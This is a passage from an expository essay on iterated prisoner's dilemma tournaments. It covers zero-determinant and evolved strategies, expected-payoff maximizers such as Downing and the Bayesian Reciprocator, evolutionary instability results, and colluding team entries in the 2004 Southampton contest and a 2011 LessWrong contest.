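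In ecological simulations and Moran processes, programs multiply according to the points they score. Dyson, in the Edge discussion, concluded from the reversal that "the strategy that is best for outcome is worst for evolution", which would follow if programs multiplied according to the matches they won.

Knight and colleagues later added Stewart and Plotkin's strategies to Axelrod's second field. ZDGTFT-2 came first with 2.834 points per round, followed by k42r with 2.825, Generous Tit for Tat with 2.819 and Tit for Tat with 2.812. The other zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking. Forgiveness raised scores slightly even without noise, but the leaders scored nearly the same in such a cooperative field.

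### Extortion in a population

In the same Edge discussion, the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak raised the main objection to extortion. A successful strategy becomes common in a population, so it increasingly meets copies of itself. If two copies each enforce a surplus twice the other's, both end up with no surplus.

In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) calculated how a milder zero-determinant strategy fares against Win-Stay Lose-Shift. This strategy doesn't extort its opponent but holds the opponent's average score at 2 points.

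| Points a round earned by | against the score-setter | against Win-Stay Lose-Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Score-setter | 2 | 2.45 |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | 2 | 3 |

The score-setter wins every match against Win-Stay Lose-Shift, but Win-Stay Lose-Shift drives it to extinction from any starting mix of the two. This happens because both strategies earn the same against the score-setter, while Win-Stay Lose-Shift earns more against itself than the score-setter earns against it. Simulations with 1,024 players gave the same result. When Adami and Hintze let the four probabilities mutate, populations that began with the score-setter evolved away from it, since a small change to any of the probabilities usually breaks the exact relation between them.

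Extortioners fare worse still, earning only 1 point a round against each other. Adami and Hintze found that zero-determinant players could avoid such low scores by recognizing each other and cooperating. Such a strategy could displace Always Defect once it made up a fifth of the population, but Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived because rivals would evolve their own ways to recognize opponents.

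*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports that extortion does poorly in large populations, where generous strategies replace it. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes extortioners as catalysts for cooperation, but says they never last. The scores above suggest how extortioners could help cooperation spread. An unconditional cooperator earns nothing among defectors, but among Extort-2 players it earns 2.25 points a round while they earn 1 from each other, so it can spread.

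### Letting a search write the strategy

People designed all of these strategies. In 1987 Axelrod instead tried a genetic algorithm, a search that copies the better-scoring candidates with random changes and repeats this for many generations. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes each candidate as a list of moves, one for every possible history of the last three rounds. A round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4³ = 64 such histories, and six more entries covered the opening of a match. That makes 70 choices between cooperation and defection, or 2⁷⁰ (about a billion trillion) possible strategies.

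Axelrod ran populations of 20 candidates that played one another for 50 to 150 generations. Most of the rules that spread resembled Tit for Tat in that they opened with cooperation, retaliated, and cooperated again once their opponents did. Cooperation sometimes collapsed into defection until reciprocating rules took over again.

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies against a fixed set of more than 170 opponents from the Axelrod-Python library. They tried several kinds of program, including lookup tables, small neural networks and finite state machines, which switch between a few internal states according to the opponent's last move. For most of these they used an evolutionary algorithm. By default, it scored 40 candidates in each generation, kept the best 10 and made variants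 by mutation and recombination. Over 500 generations, this required about 20,000 evaluations, each against the whole set of opponents.

They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds per match and no noise. Search had produced all of the top 11 strategies. Tit for Tat did not win once. The top strategy, a lookup table called EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, averaged 2.955 points a round.

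### Inside EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2

The three twos in the name stand for the opponent's first two moves in the match, the opponent's latest two, and the player's own latest two. Each of these six moves is either a cooperation or a defection, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. The table lists one move for each combination, and the program plays the move listed for the current one.

The opponent's first two moves are fixed once played, so the 64 entries form four smaller tables of 16, and those two moves determine which table the program uses for the rest of the match. Harper and colleagues found that tables with access to the opponent's opening moves generally beat tables without it.

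Press and Dyson proved that remembering more than the opponent brings no advantage in a single pairing, because some rule with the shorter memory would always produce the same scores. But the equivalent rule can differ from one opponent to the next, and in a tournament a longer memory helps a program tell its opponents apart.

The search compared payoffs thousands of times before the tournament started, but the table it produced doesn't represent payoffs, forecasts or beliefs about the other player. The program is longer than Tit for Tat but no more capable of planning. Like Tit for Tat, it would make the same moves if the payoffs changed, at least until someone ran the search again.

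Harper and colleagues report that their best strategies never defected first and cooperated with other strong players, but quickly learned to punish or exploit weak ones. One trained rule that remembers only the previous round shows this pattern. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, about half the time after an opponent exploits it, and 12% of the time after mutual defection. After defecting against a cooperator, it always defects again, whereas Tit for Tat would cooperate. Because the rule never defects first, it always cooperates with a steady cooperator in a match without noise. But an opponent that defects, then cooperates while the rule is defecting, will keep losing points for as long as it cooperates.

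The search did not find extortion, although it rewarded only the candidate's own score. Harper and colleagues suggest this may be because several of the training opponents retaliate harshly. In a typical tournament, EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 won only about 48 of its 175 matches, compared with about 162 for Always Defect. None of the 15 strategies with the most match wins was among the 15 highest scorers.

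### The field of 272

Knight and colleagues drew their hypothetical tournaments from a contest among 272 strategies. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 again came first in that contest, with 2.802 points a round, and search had produced 11 of the top 16 strategies. The best strategy designed by a person was Omega Tit for Tat, which can break out of alternating retaliation and came third with 2.786. The best of the 1980 entries, k42r, came 16th with 2.735.

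The trained strategies had trained against an earlier version of the Axelrod-Python library, which supplied most of the field, so this was not an independent test of them. In the hypothetical tournaments, which are a useful check, strategies were added one at a time to Axelrod's 63 programs, and none of the added strategies won. One of them was EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, the table that beat 271 rivals in 2025, so it would probably have lost in 1980.

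Noise also changes the ranking. When Harper and colleagues gave every move a 5% chance of flipping, EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 dropped out of the top 15. They point out that two rounds of recent history are hard to interpret when an error, a retaliation and an apology can all look alike. DBS, a human-written program that builds a model of its opponent during the match, came first. A neural network and a finite state machine, both produced by a search that included noise, came second and third. In the field of 272 with 5% noise, one of the 1980 programs came third, so some of the complexity that had seemed unnecessary in Axelrod's tournament was useful under noise.

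### Traits of winners

Results that depend this much on which strategies compete are a poor basis for general advice, so Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) varied the competitors in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*. They drew 11,400 random groups of 3 to 195 strategies and ran each group through four tournaments: one with a fixed match length, one with noise, one with random match endings, and one with both noise and random endings. Their main analysis of these 45,600 tournaments leaves out those with more than a 10% chance of a flipped move or of a match ending after any given round.

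No strategy did well in every type of tournament, but winners tended to share five traits, four of which qualify or contradict Axelrod's recommendations.

| Axelrod's advice | What winners did in the later tournaments |
|---|---|
| Be nice | Were nice when there was no noise or matches were long |
| Reciprocate both cooperation and defection | Retaliated readily in short matches and were more generous under noise |
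| Don't be envious | Were a little envious |
| Don't be too clever | Were often clever |
| (no equivalent) | Adapted to the field, cooperating about as often as its average member |

"A little envious" means that winners exploited some opponents but did not try to exploit all of them. Glynatsi and colleagues think this is why zero-determinant extortioners rank low, because with one round of memory they cannot return to mutual cooperation when they meet a strong player. "Clever" covers trained tables and automata as well as programs like DBS, so it describes complicated behaviour rather than planning.

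Tit for Tat may also have succeeded early on because it matched the field's average rate of cooperation. It copies its opponents' moves, so it cooperates about as often as they do without having to measure their rate.

These are correlations within one library of strategies, and the statistical models account for only 37% to 54% of the variation in rank. Winners of noisy tournaments often cooperated about half the time after an opponent had exploited them. Yet across all the strategies, more forgiveness of this kind went with a worse rank in every type of tournament, though the association was by far the weakest in noisy ones. Under noise, generosity seems to be a trait that does little harm and that several good strategies happen to share, more than a reason they win.

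### Why no strategy is safe from every invader

In an evolving population, a winning strategy also has to survive new mutants. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, every rare mutant does worse. No strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable in this sense. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* credits the result to Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein in 1984, and Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum published a well-known version in 1987.

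A strategy prescribes a move for every possible history, but a population of identical players produces very few of those histories. A mutant that plays differently only in the others scores the same as the residents. Always Cooperate can therefore spread by chance among Tit for Tat players and let defectors in, as in the cycles that Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak found. In matches of 10 rounds, a rare defector does better than the residents once unconditional cooperators exceed four ninths of the population.

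In Boyd and Lorberbaum's example, which does not depend on such drift, mutation occasionally produces a suspicious version of Tit for Tat that defects in the first round and then copies its opponent. Ordinary Tit for Tat and this mutant take turns defecting, so Tit for Tat scores 25 points in 10 rounds. Tit for Two Tats ignores the mutant's single defection and scores 27. Tit for Tat and Tit for Two Tats do equally well in all other pairings among these players, so Tit for Two Tats increases relative to Tit for Tat as long as the suspicious mutants keep appearing.

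A population of defectors is no safer from invasion. The suspicious mutant also defects in every round there, so it earns what the defectors earn. If its share rises by chance above about a tenth of the population, Tit for Two Tats can invade, because the 27 points it gets from each suspicious player make up for what it loses to the defectors.

García and van Veelen (2016) generalized this in *In and out of equilibrium I*. The repeated game has infinitely many Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by switching strategy alone, and some are cooperative while others are not. They proved that if another round is likely enough, every one of these equilibria can be invaded in two steps. A mutant that does as well as the existing strategy spreads first, which then allows a strategy that could not have invaded by itself to spread. The population is therefore expected to cycle between cooperation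 and defection, with no final winner.

Noise weakens the argument, because errors eventually produce every history, which exposes differences between strategies that would otherwise behave alike. For instance, Win-Stay Lose-Shift starts exploiting an unconditional cooperator after a single accidental defection, which stops such cooperators from spreading unnoticed. But noise doesn't necessarily stop the cycles. They appeared in simulations that Kristian Lindgren published in 1991, some of which included mistakes and ran for up to 90,000 generations.

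Some strategies still last much longer than others. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes CAPRI, a strategy that remembers the last three rounds. It took over simulated populations under a wide range of conditions. The paper describes CAPRI as evolutionarily robust, meaning that selection never favours a mutant's takeover. This is weaker than stability, because a harmless mutant can still spread by chance.

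The theorem covers every rule that turns a history of play into a move, including one that models its opponent and calculates the best reply, so greater intelligence does not remove the problem. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that how much a population cooperates therefore depends less on how sophisticated its players are than on which mutants tend to appear.

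## Expected-payoff maximizers in the prisoner's dilemma

Nearly all the winners so far have been fixed rules, either written by a person or found by a search. A few entrants instead submitted programs that compared expected payoffs during the match and chose moves to maximize their own. Their results range from tenth place out of 15 to dominance of a whole population.

### Downing's arithmetic

Downing, the more important of the two kingmakers in Axelrod's first tournament, was an expected-payoff maximizer. Axelrod explains that its principle, "outcome maximization", came from a 1975 attempt to describe how people play the prisoner's dilemma in laboratories.

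The program keeps estimates of *c*, the chance that its opponent cooperates after Downing has cooperated, and *d*, the chance that it cooperates after Downing has defected. Under the usual payoffs, cooperating throughout earns an expected 3*c* points a round, and defecting throughout earns 1 + 4*d*. Alternating earns (1 + 4*c* + 3*d*)/2, because Downing defects while the opponent is responding to a cooperation and cooperates while it is responding to a defection.

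| Opponent | *c* | *d* | Cooperate | Defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown (Downing's starting estimates) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Always Cooperate | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Always Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

These answers are sensible for all four opponents. Steady cooperation is best only if *c* is greater than (1 + 3*d*)/2, so the opponent has to reward cooperation much more often than defection.

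Downing's trouble came from its initial estimates, which put the probability that the opponent would cooperate at 0.5 whether Downing cooperated or defected. The best reply to an opponent whose moves don't depend on Downing's is to defect, so Downing defected in the first round. It replaced the initial estimates as soon as it had observed replies to its own moves, but the opponent's first move was not a reply, so Downing had nothing to update on by the second round and defected again.

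Here is how a match with Tit for Tat goes if Downing follows Axelrod's description:

| Round | *c* | *d* | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Downing | Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | defects | cooperates |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | defects | defects |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | cooperates | defects |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | cooperates | cooperates |
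| 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | cooperates | cooperates |

Both players cooperate from then on. Tit for Tat finishes with 597 points, which is the score it actually got in the tournament.

Only Tit for Tat and the runner-up, by Tideman and Chieruzzi, led Downing to estimate that cooperating would earn more points. Friedman's program never cooperated again after the opening defection, so both of Downing's estimates fell to zero and Downing defected for the rest of the match. Nydegger's program, by contrast, must have kept cooperating while Downing defected, because it scored 158 points, fewer than the 200 it would have earned from 200 rounds of mutual defection.

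Downing also did badly against itself. Two copies both defect in rounds 1 and 2, then both cooperate in round 3 for the reason shown in the table. But each copy counts the other's cooperation as a reply to its own defection in round 2, which raises *d* to 0.5 and makes defection look better again. Both defect in round 4, and each counts the other's defection as a reply to its own cooperation in round 3, which lowers *c* to zero. They then defect until the end, scoring 202 points each out of a possible 600. Each copy calculates correctly from its estimates, but it wrongly treats the other's moves as replies when both are making the same calculation at the same time.

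### Better starting beliefs

Downing finished tenth in the first tournament. Axelrod found that it would have won by a large margin if its designer had chosen the program's two starting numbers to assume that opponents were responsive, and left the rest unchanged.

Axelrod published this finding before the second tournament, and three people acted on it. Leslie Downing and Stanley Quayle each submitted the revised program, and Steve Newman, who was eleven, submitted a slightly modified version. Revised Downing finished in the bottom half.

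One reason was Tester, the program that defects every other round against players who don't retaliate. It cooperates after slightly more than half of such a player's cooperative moves. All three versions of Downing calculated that the best response was to go on cooperating. The formulas could give that result if *d* was still at an optimistic starting value of zero and *c* was just over 0.5. Cooperating would then be worth just over 1.5 points a round, alternating very slightly less, and defecting 1.

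A single defection would have made Tester switch to Tit for Tat, showing that the calculation was wrong and raising the revised program's earnings from about 1.5 points a round to nearly 3. But a program that never defects gets no evidence about what happens when it does. The original Downing's pessimism had at least made it defect, which provided some of that evidence. Tit for Tat automatically retaliated against Tester's opening defection, which triggered the switch without any calculation of whether a defection was worth trying.

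### Marinoff's maximizing family

In his doctoral thesis, *Strategic Interaction in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the philosopher Louis Marinoff ran a tournament of 20 strategies, grouped into families, as a continuation of Axelrod's. One family consisted of four expected-utility maximizers, MEU, MAD, MAE and MAC, with different initial weightings of cooperation and defection. The family did relatively well, and Marinoff concludes in favour of maximizing weighted towards cooperation. He also ran an ecological simulation and smaller tournaments among combinations of the 20 strategies, and argues that no strategy or family is the best outright.

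Marinoff then studied matches between the maximizers themselves and found weaknesses in how they make decisions. A simplified example shows how two nearly identical maximizers can fail to cooperate. Suppose each player cooperates at random 90% of the time for the first 100 rounds and tallies the results. From then on, it makes whichever move has earned more points on average.

With average luck, both players cooperate in 81 of the 100 opening rounds, each defects alone in nine, and both defect in one. Cooperation has then averaged 2.7 points a round and defection 4.6, so both players defect. Mutual defection gives each player only 1 point a round, so after 12 such rounds the average for defection drops below 2.7. Both players then return to cooperation and stay there.

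This depends on A and B switching in the same round. Suppose instead that A defected alone in 6 of the opening rounds and B in 12, which could easily happen by chance.

| Average points from | A: cooperating | A: defecting | B: cooperating | B: defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening 100 rounds | 2.61 | 4.43 | 2.79 | 4.69 |
| After 8 rounds of mutual defection | 2.61 | 2.60 | 2.79 | 3.29 |
| After A cooperates and B defects | 2.59 | 2.60 | 2.79 | 3.36 |

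After eight rounds of mutual defection, A is ready to cooperate but B is not. When A cooperates, A earns nothing and B earns 5. A's record now favours defection again, and B's favours it more strongly than before. The two programs have identical code, but a few accidents early in the match have let B exploit A.

### The Bayesian Reciprocator

A more recent maximizer asks what sort of player its opponent is. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, describe a program called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility, but its utility includes other players' points:

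*U* = own payoff + (partner's payoff × probability that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator)

With more than two players, it adds a term like the last one for each additional player. A program gives the partner's points the same weight as its own if it is certain the partner is its own kind, and no weight if it is certain the partner is not.

At the start, the program assigns a probability of 0.5 to its partner being of its own type and divides the rest equally among the other types in the contest. After each move, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, based on how likely each type was to make that move. The calculation accounts for the unintended actions that players sometimes take.

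In a game where one player can give up 1 point to give the other 3, giving changes the program's utility by −1 + 3*b*, where *b* is the probability that the partner is of its own type. The program therefore gives whenever *b* is above 1/3, and since *b* starts at 50%, it gives at first. Suppose that 2.5% of actions are random and the only other types are Selfish, which never gives up points to help, and Altruistic, which values everyone's points equally. If the partner refuses to give on its first turn, *b* falls to about 2% and the program stops giving. If the partner gives three times and then refuses once, *b* stays at about two thirds, because by then the refusal is much more likely to be an error than a sign of selfishness. Unlike Generous Tit for Tat, which forgives at a fixed rate, the program forgives more readily when it has more reason to trust its partner.

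A refusal can also be a justified response to an earlier refusal. To tell whether it is, the program has to estimate what its partner believes about it, including what the partner thinks the program believes, and so on without end. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by having each player work out what an outsider would conclude from the events both players saw. If Bob refuses to give and Alice then refuses too, Bob can infer that she may be a reciprocator who took his refusal as a sign that he is selfish.

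In the first set of simulations, the payoffs, the number of options and the number of players (two or three) varied from game to game. A rule such as Tit for Tat cannot play these games because no option is labeled "cooperate". The Bayesian Reciprocator competed against Selfish and Altruistic players in a population of ten, with selection following a Moran process with mutation. It was the most common type in the long run when each pair played at least three games. With nine games per pair, it stayed ahead of Selfish players at error rates up to about 30%.

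The program could also cooperate with strangers. When players met only once but could watch other players' games, it inferred their types from what it saw, with no change to its code. Mistaken observations did more damage here than mistaken actions, because each program assumes that everyone saw the same events, and their beliefs diverge when that is false. Selfish players took over once 7.5% of observations were wrong.

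Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues then tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against Always Defect, Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat, Generous Tit for Tat, Win-Stay Lose-Shift, an extortioner and Forgiver, which defects only after cooperating with a defector. They simulated populations of 100 and varied the error rate, the length of matches and the ratio of benefit to cost. Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, Always Defect was the most common strategy except when errors were rare or cooperation was very profitable. With it, cooperation survived in many more settings, and it was the most common strategy in nearly all of them. The simpler rules stopped sustaining cooperation at error rates above 10%, while the Bayesian Reciprocator sustained it at two to three times that rate. It also did well against every deterministic rule that remembers only one round.

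### Why this maximizer succeeded

Downing and the Bayesian Reciprocator both start with a probability of 0.5, but with opposite effects. For Downing, this is the chance that an opponent will cooperate whatever Downing does, so its best opening is to defect. For the Bayesian Reciprocator, it is the chance that its partner deserves cooperation, which is enough to make it cooperate first whenever the benefit is more than twice the cost. What the probability refers to matters more than its exact value, since Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found that their results held for other starting probabilities.

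The programs also differ in what they can learn. Downing's two estimates cannot represent an opponent whose reply depends on more than Downing's last move, such as Tit for Two Tats. The Bayesian Reciprocator chooses among complete descriptions of how players behave. Its designers gave it a list of possible types that included every type in the contest, a large advantage that no entrant in Axelrod's tournaments had. The simulations are good evidence that inference beats fixed rules when the opponent's true type is on the program's list, but they do not test opponents that fit none of the listed types. DBS, which also models its opponent, won Harper and colleagues' noisy tournament against a much more varied field, so the advantage of inference under noise does not depend entirely on having the right list.

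In an evolving population, the most important difference between Downing and the Bayesian Reciprocator is how each treats copies of itself. Two copies of Downing end up defecting, while two Bayesian Reciprocators start by cooperating and become more confident with each round. The Bayesian Reciprocator is slower to distinguish its own kind from Altruists, which cooperate unconditionally, because both cooperate at first. Once it does, it stops giving to the Altruists, so they cannot spread unnoticed among Bayesian Reciprocators as they can among Tit for Tat players.

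### What a perfect maximizer could gain against an imitator

Some simple rules limit how far ahead even a flawless optimizer can get. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2013) examines how large a points lead an opponent can build against Tit for Tat if it knows which rule it is facing and what the first move will be, never makes a mistake and plans indefinitely far ahead. The paper calls Tit for Tat "essentially unbeatable" in a game if this lead can never exceed the largest payoff difference possible in a single round.

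They prove that, among symmetric two-player games, this holds for all exact potential games and no others. A symmetric two-player game is an exact potential game if each move *x* can be given a number *f*(*x*) such that the difference between the players' scores in any round equals the difference between the numbers for their moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the number is 5 for defection and 0 for cooperation.

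The proof that Tit for Tat is safe in such games is short. Call the opponent's moves *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and Tit for Tat's first move *y*₀. Since Tit for Tat repeats the opponent's previous move, the opponent's total lead after three rounds is

[*f*(*x*₀) − *f*(*y*₀)] + [*f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₀)] + [*f*(*x*₂) − *f*(*x*₁)] = *f*(*x*₂) − *f*(*y*₀)

However many rounds are played, everything in the difference between the two players' total scores cancels except the effects of the opponent's last move and Tit for Tat's first. The opponent therefore never leads Tit for Tat by more than a single round can produce, which is five points with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used in Axelrod's tournaments. *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (2021) connects this to Press and Dyson's work by proving that Tit for Tat forces equal average scores in exactly the same class of games.

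Every symmetric game with two moves belongs to the class, as do standard models of public goods and of two firms competing on output when demand is linear. Rock-paper-scissors does not, because rock would need a higher number than scissors, scissors than paper, and paper than rock. Tit for Tat copies its opponent's previous move, so an opponent can beat it in every round of that game by playing whatever beats that move.

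*Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) grew out of an experiment in which people played against learning programs in a simulated two-firm market. It reports that people on average easily beat every program except one that copied whichever player had just earned more. It also proves that an opponent can build an unlimited lead over this imitator only if the gaps between the players' scores contain a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors.

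Programs that predict and optimize have no such protection. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012), in *Once Beaten, Never Again*, point out that an opponent can exploit many of them by being stubborn. They illustrate imitation with the game of chicken, which also shows this weakness. Two drivers who both swerve get 3 points each, and two who both go straight get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Suppose an opponent goes straight in all 100 rounds against each of two programs. One is Tit for Tat, which starts with a swerve. The other always makes the best reply to the move it expects, so here it swerves.

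| Rival | Rival's points | Stubborn opponent's points | Opponent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Best replier | 100 | 400 | 300 |

Tit for Tat keeps the gap to 3 points, but it earns 1 point in 100 rounds while the best replier earns 100. The theorem limits only how far an opponent can get ahead, and a strategy can avoid falling behind by keeping both players' scores low. Always Defect has the same guarantee in the prisoner's dilemma. Duersch and colleagues argue that imitators face no evolutionary pressure in games like chicken, because no opponent can do much better than they do. That holds for a contest that rewards finishing ahead, but in most of the contests described so far, programs multiply according to total points, so a program that is hard to beat must also score well.

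### When selection favours other goals

Unlike a maximizer of points, the stubborn driver goes straight even when the other driver does too, earning 0 instead of the 1 it would get by swerving. Yet it collected 400 points against the best replier, four times the best replier's score, because the best replier adjusted to it. Economists including Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel have studied the general form of this effect, in which selection can favour agents that do not maximize their own material payoff. In these models, agents choose rationally according to their preferences but multiply according to the points they receive.

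Suppose a population playing Chicken contains Materialists, who care only about points, and Stubborn players, who enjoy going straight so much that they always do. Everyone can see which type the other player is. Two Materialists each swerve half the time, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium, and average 2 points. A Materialist who meets a Stubborn player swerves.

| Points earned by | against a Materialist | against a Stubborn player |
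|---|---|---|
| Materialist | 2 | 1 |
| Stubborn player | 4 | 0 |

A lone Stubborn player among Materialists earns 4 points a game while they earn 2 from each other, so its type spreads. It stops spreading when Stubborn players make up two thirds of the population and both types average 1.33 points. The Stubborn preference survives selection even though it loses its owner points whenever two Stubborn players meet, and everyone earns less than in a population of Materialists alone.

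The advantage disappears if players cannot see each other's preferences. Materialists would then swerve half the time against everyone, and a lone Stubborn player would average 2 points, the same as the Materialists. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that earlier models of how cooperative preferences evolve needed either publicly visible preferences or a tendency for similar players to meet. The Bayesian Reciprocator needs neither, because it infers its partner's preferences from behaviour, and a selfish player can pass for a reciprocator only by giving up some of its own payoff to cooperate.

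The Bayesian Reciprocator maximizes a utility that includes its partner's payoff, although the Moran process selects only on the points each player receives. The Selfish player in the same simulations maximizes only its own points. It won when matches were very short or errors were very common, but lost in most other settings because the players whose cooperation would have raised its score inferred that it was selfish and stopped cooperating with it.

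## Entrants who coordinated: teams, cliques and programs that read each other's code

The Bayesian Reciprocator must infer from a partner's moves whether the partner is the same kind of program. Someone who enters several programs in the same tournament can make recognition much easier by giving them a secret signal.

### Southampton's teams

In 2004 Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao ran a new version of Axelrod's tournament to mark its twentieth anniversary, and invited researchers to enter more than one program. A group at the University of Southampton entered 112 of the 223 programs. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) explains how the Southampton programs worked together.

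They formed four teams of 28. Every program opened each match with a fixed sequence of seven moves. Team leaders used one sequence and ordinary members another. Each program's later moves depended on whether it recognized its opponent's opening.

| | Facing a leader | Facing an ordinary member | Facing anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | always cooperates | always defects | cooperates twice, then plays Tit for Tat |
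| Ordinary member | always cooperates | always cooperates | always defects |

A leader therefore collected 5 points a round from each member it recognized, while the members held rivals to about 1.

In one league of the contest, noise could flip moves and spoil the signal. If one move in ten flips, two players both complete a seven-move sequence without an error only 23% of the time. The group used an error-correcting code, as engineers do to send data over unreliable lines. Its seven moves carried four moves' worth of information, and the other three let a program identify the sequence even if one move had flipped. That raised the chance of mutual recognition to 72%. For a second contest in 2005, the group used 15 moves and could tolerate three errors, which raised the chance to 89%.

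Slany and Kienreich print the top of the 2004 table for the league without noise in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Southampton's programs took the first three places, with 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points. Grim Trigger, which cooperates until its opponent defects once and then always defects, came fourth with 100,611. It suited a field in which many programs defected on every outsider. Slany and Kienreich's own Omega Tit for Tat, which later came third in the field of 272, was seven points behind it. Southampton also had "a load of utter failures" at the bottom of the table that had sacrificed their own scores for the team, according to a press report quoted in *TFT KO'd by TSG in IPD* (2004), a discussion on the website MetaFilter.

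The winning leader played plain Tit for Tat against outsiders, so its success came from its helpers. Rogers and colleagues tested this arrangement in a field of 18 standard programs with 10% noise. Without a team, Tit for Tat came sixth. When they added a leader and four members, the leader averaged 2.57 points a round and Tit for Tat averaged 2.10, and the team produced the winner in 96% of the tournaments.

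### Whether the team won

The university's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), described the method as collusion. *Iterated PD* (Bertram, 2004) reported the result on the blog Crooked Timber, where John Quiggin disputed in the comments that the confederates had "won".

A member's sacrifice helps its leader but lowers the team's total, because the two earn 5 points a round between them, while two cooperators earn 6. Without noise, members that sacrifice themselves usually score badly. But in Rogers and colleagues' noisy experiments, teams of three or more had a higher average score than the best outsider, because members kept cooperating with one another after errors that made other programs retaliate. Teams of that size also won every time in these experiments when the program with the lowest total score was repeatedly removed.

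Slany and Kienreich had a different complaint, that the organizers had admitted only one of the more than 10,000 clones in their team. They calculated that 100 more clones would have put their leader 43% ahead of Southampton's. The 2004 result therefore seems to reflect how many entries each group got accepted. In 2005 the organizers limited each institution to 20 programs. Slany and Kienreich's team won the league without noise that year, and Southampton's won the league with noise.

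Banning teams is harder than limiting them. Slany and Kienreich prove that no general procedure can determine whether a set of programs is colluding, and they had trouble judging even a simple case, a 2005 league that allowed only one program per entrant. Two low-scoring programs apparently helped the leaders by accident, in a way that looked like collusion. They let APavlov, which narrowly beat Omega Tit for Tat, exploit them after a particular series of moves that looked like a secret signal. But they had also given in to Omega Tit for Tat, which Slany and Kienreich knew had no helpers. Both leading programs try to repair broken cooperation, and their attempts had apparently set off the behaviour.

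Nobody can rerun the 2004 contest with the teams excluded, because its source code is unavailable (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2016, *An Open Framework for the Reproducible Study of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*).

### Defecting before everyone else does

In 2011 readers of LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, held a contest in which success depended on guessing what the other entrants would do. The organizer received 25 entries, kept one copy of each of the 21 distinct strategies and added a random player. Every match lasted exactly 100 rounds, and everyone knew it. Players got 4 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 7.

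Tit for Tat cannot punish a defection in round 100, the last round. But if every program defects in round 100 anyway, defecting in round 99 brings no extra punishment, and the same argument then applies to round 98. The table shows the scores of programs that play Tit for Tat until a chosen round and defect from then on.

| Starts defecting in | Score against a round-98 defector | Score against a round-99 defector | Score against a round-100 defector |
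|---|---|---|---|
| Round 98 | 391 | 397 | 397 |
| Round 99 | 390 | 394 | 400 |
| Round 100 | 390 | 393 | 397 |

Starting one round before the opponent gains points, but starting earlier than that loses them. The best choice therefore depends on how far ahead the other entrants have thought.

A program by a user called malthrin won the round robin. It played Tit for Tat, but stopped cooperating with any opponent that defected in the first few rounds, and always defected in rounds 99 and 100. Second Chance, by benelliott, defected from round 98 onward and came third. The programs that were never the first to defect all finished outside the top five.

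The second stage was an ecological simulation that began with 90 copies of each strategy and ran for 100 generations. Malthrin's program won again, with the same runner-up as in the first stage. The organizer then ran a longer simulation that added 11 strategies from readers of his blog. At generation 600, only three strategies remained. Malthrin's program was still the most common, and the other two were Second Chance and a blog reader's program that, like Malthrin's, defected in the last two rounds. Second Chance beat both by 397 points to 390 and, some time after generation 1,000, had 1,374 copies to their combined 625. Defecting from round 99 had been the better choice only while some opponents started defecting later or never defected, and once those were gone, defecting from round 98 was better.

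Each of these three programs used a fixed round number, which its author had chosen in advance by guessing what everyone else would guess. Another entry, RackBlockShooter, used Bayes' rule during the match to estimate how its opponent's cooperation depended on its own. It scored less than the random player and was extinct by generation 6. According to the organizer, it lost more points by experimenting on its opponents than it gained from what it learned.

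EvilAlliance did just as badly. It tried to recognize copies of itself by opening with five defections and cooperating only with programs that did the same. Southampton had used a similar method with 112 programs, but EvilAlliance had no copies to meet in the round robin and made up less than 5% of the population at the start of the second stage.

### The Darwin Game

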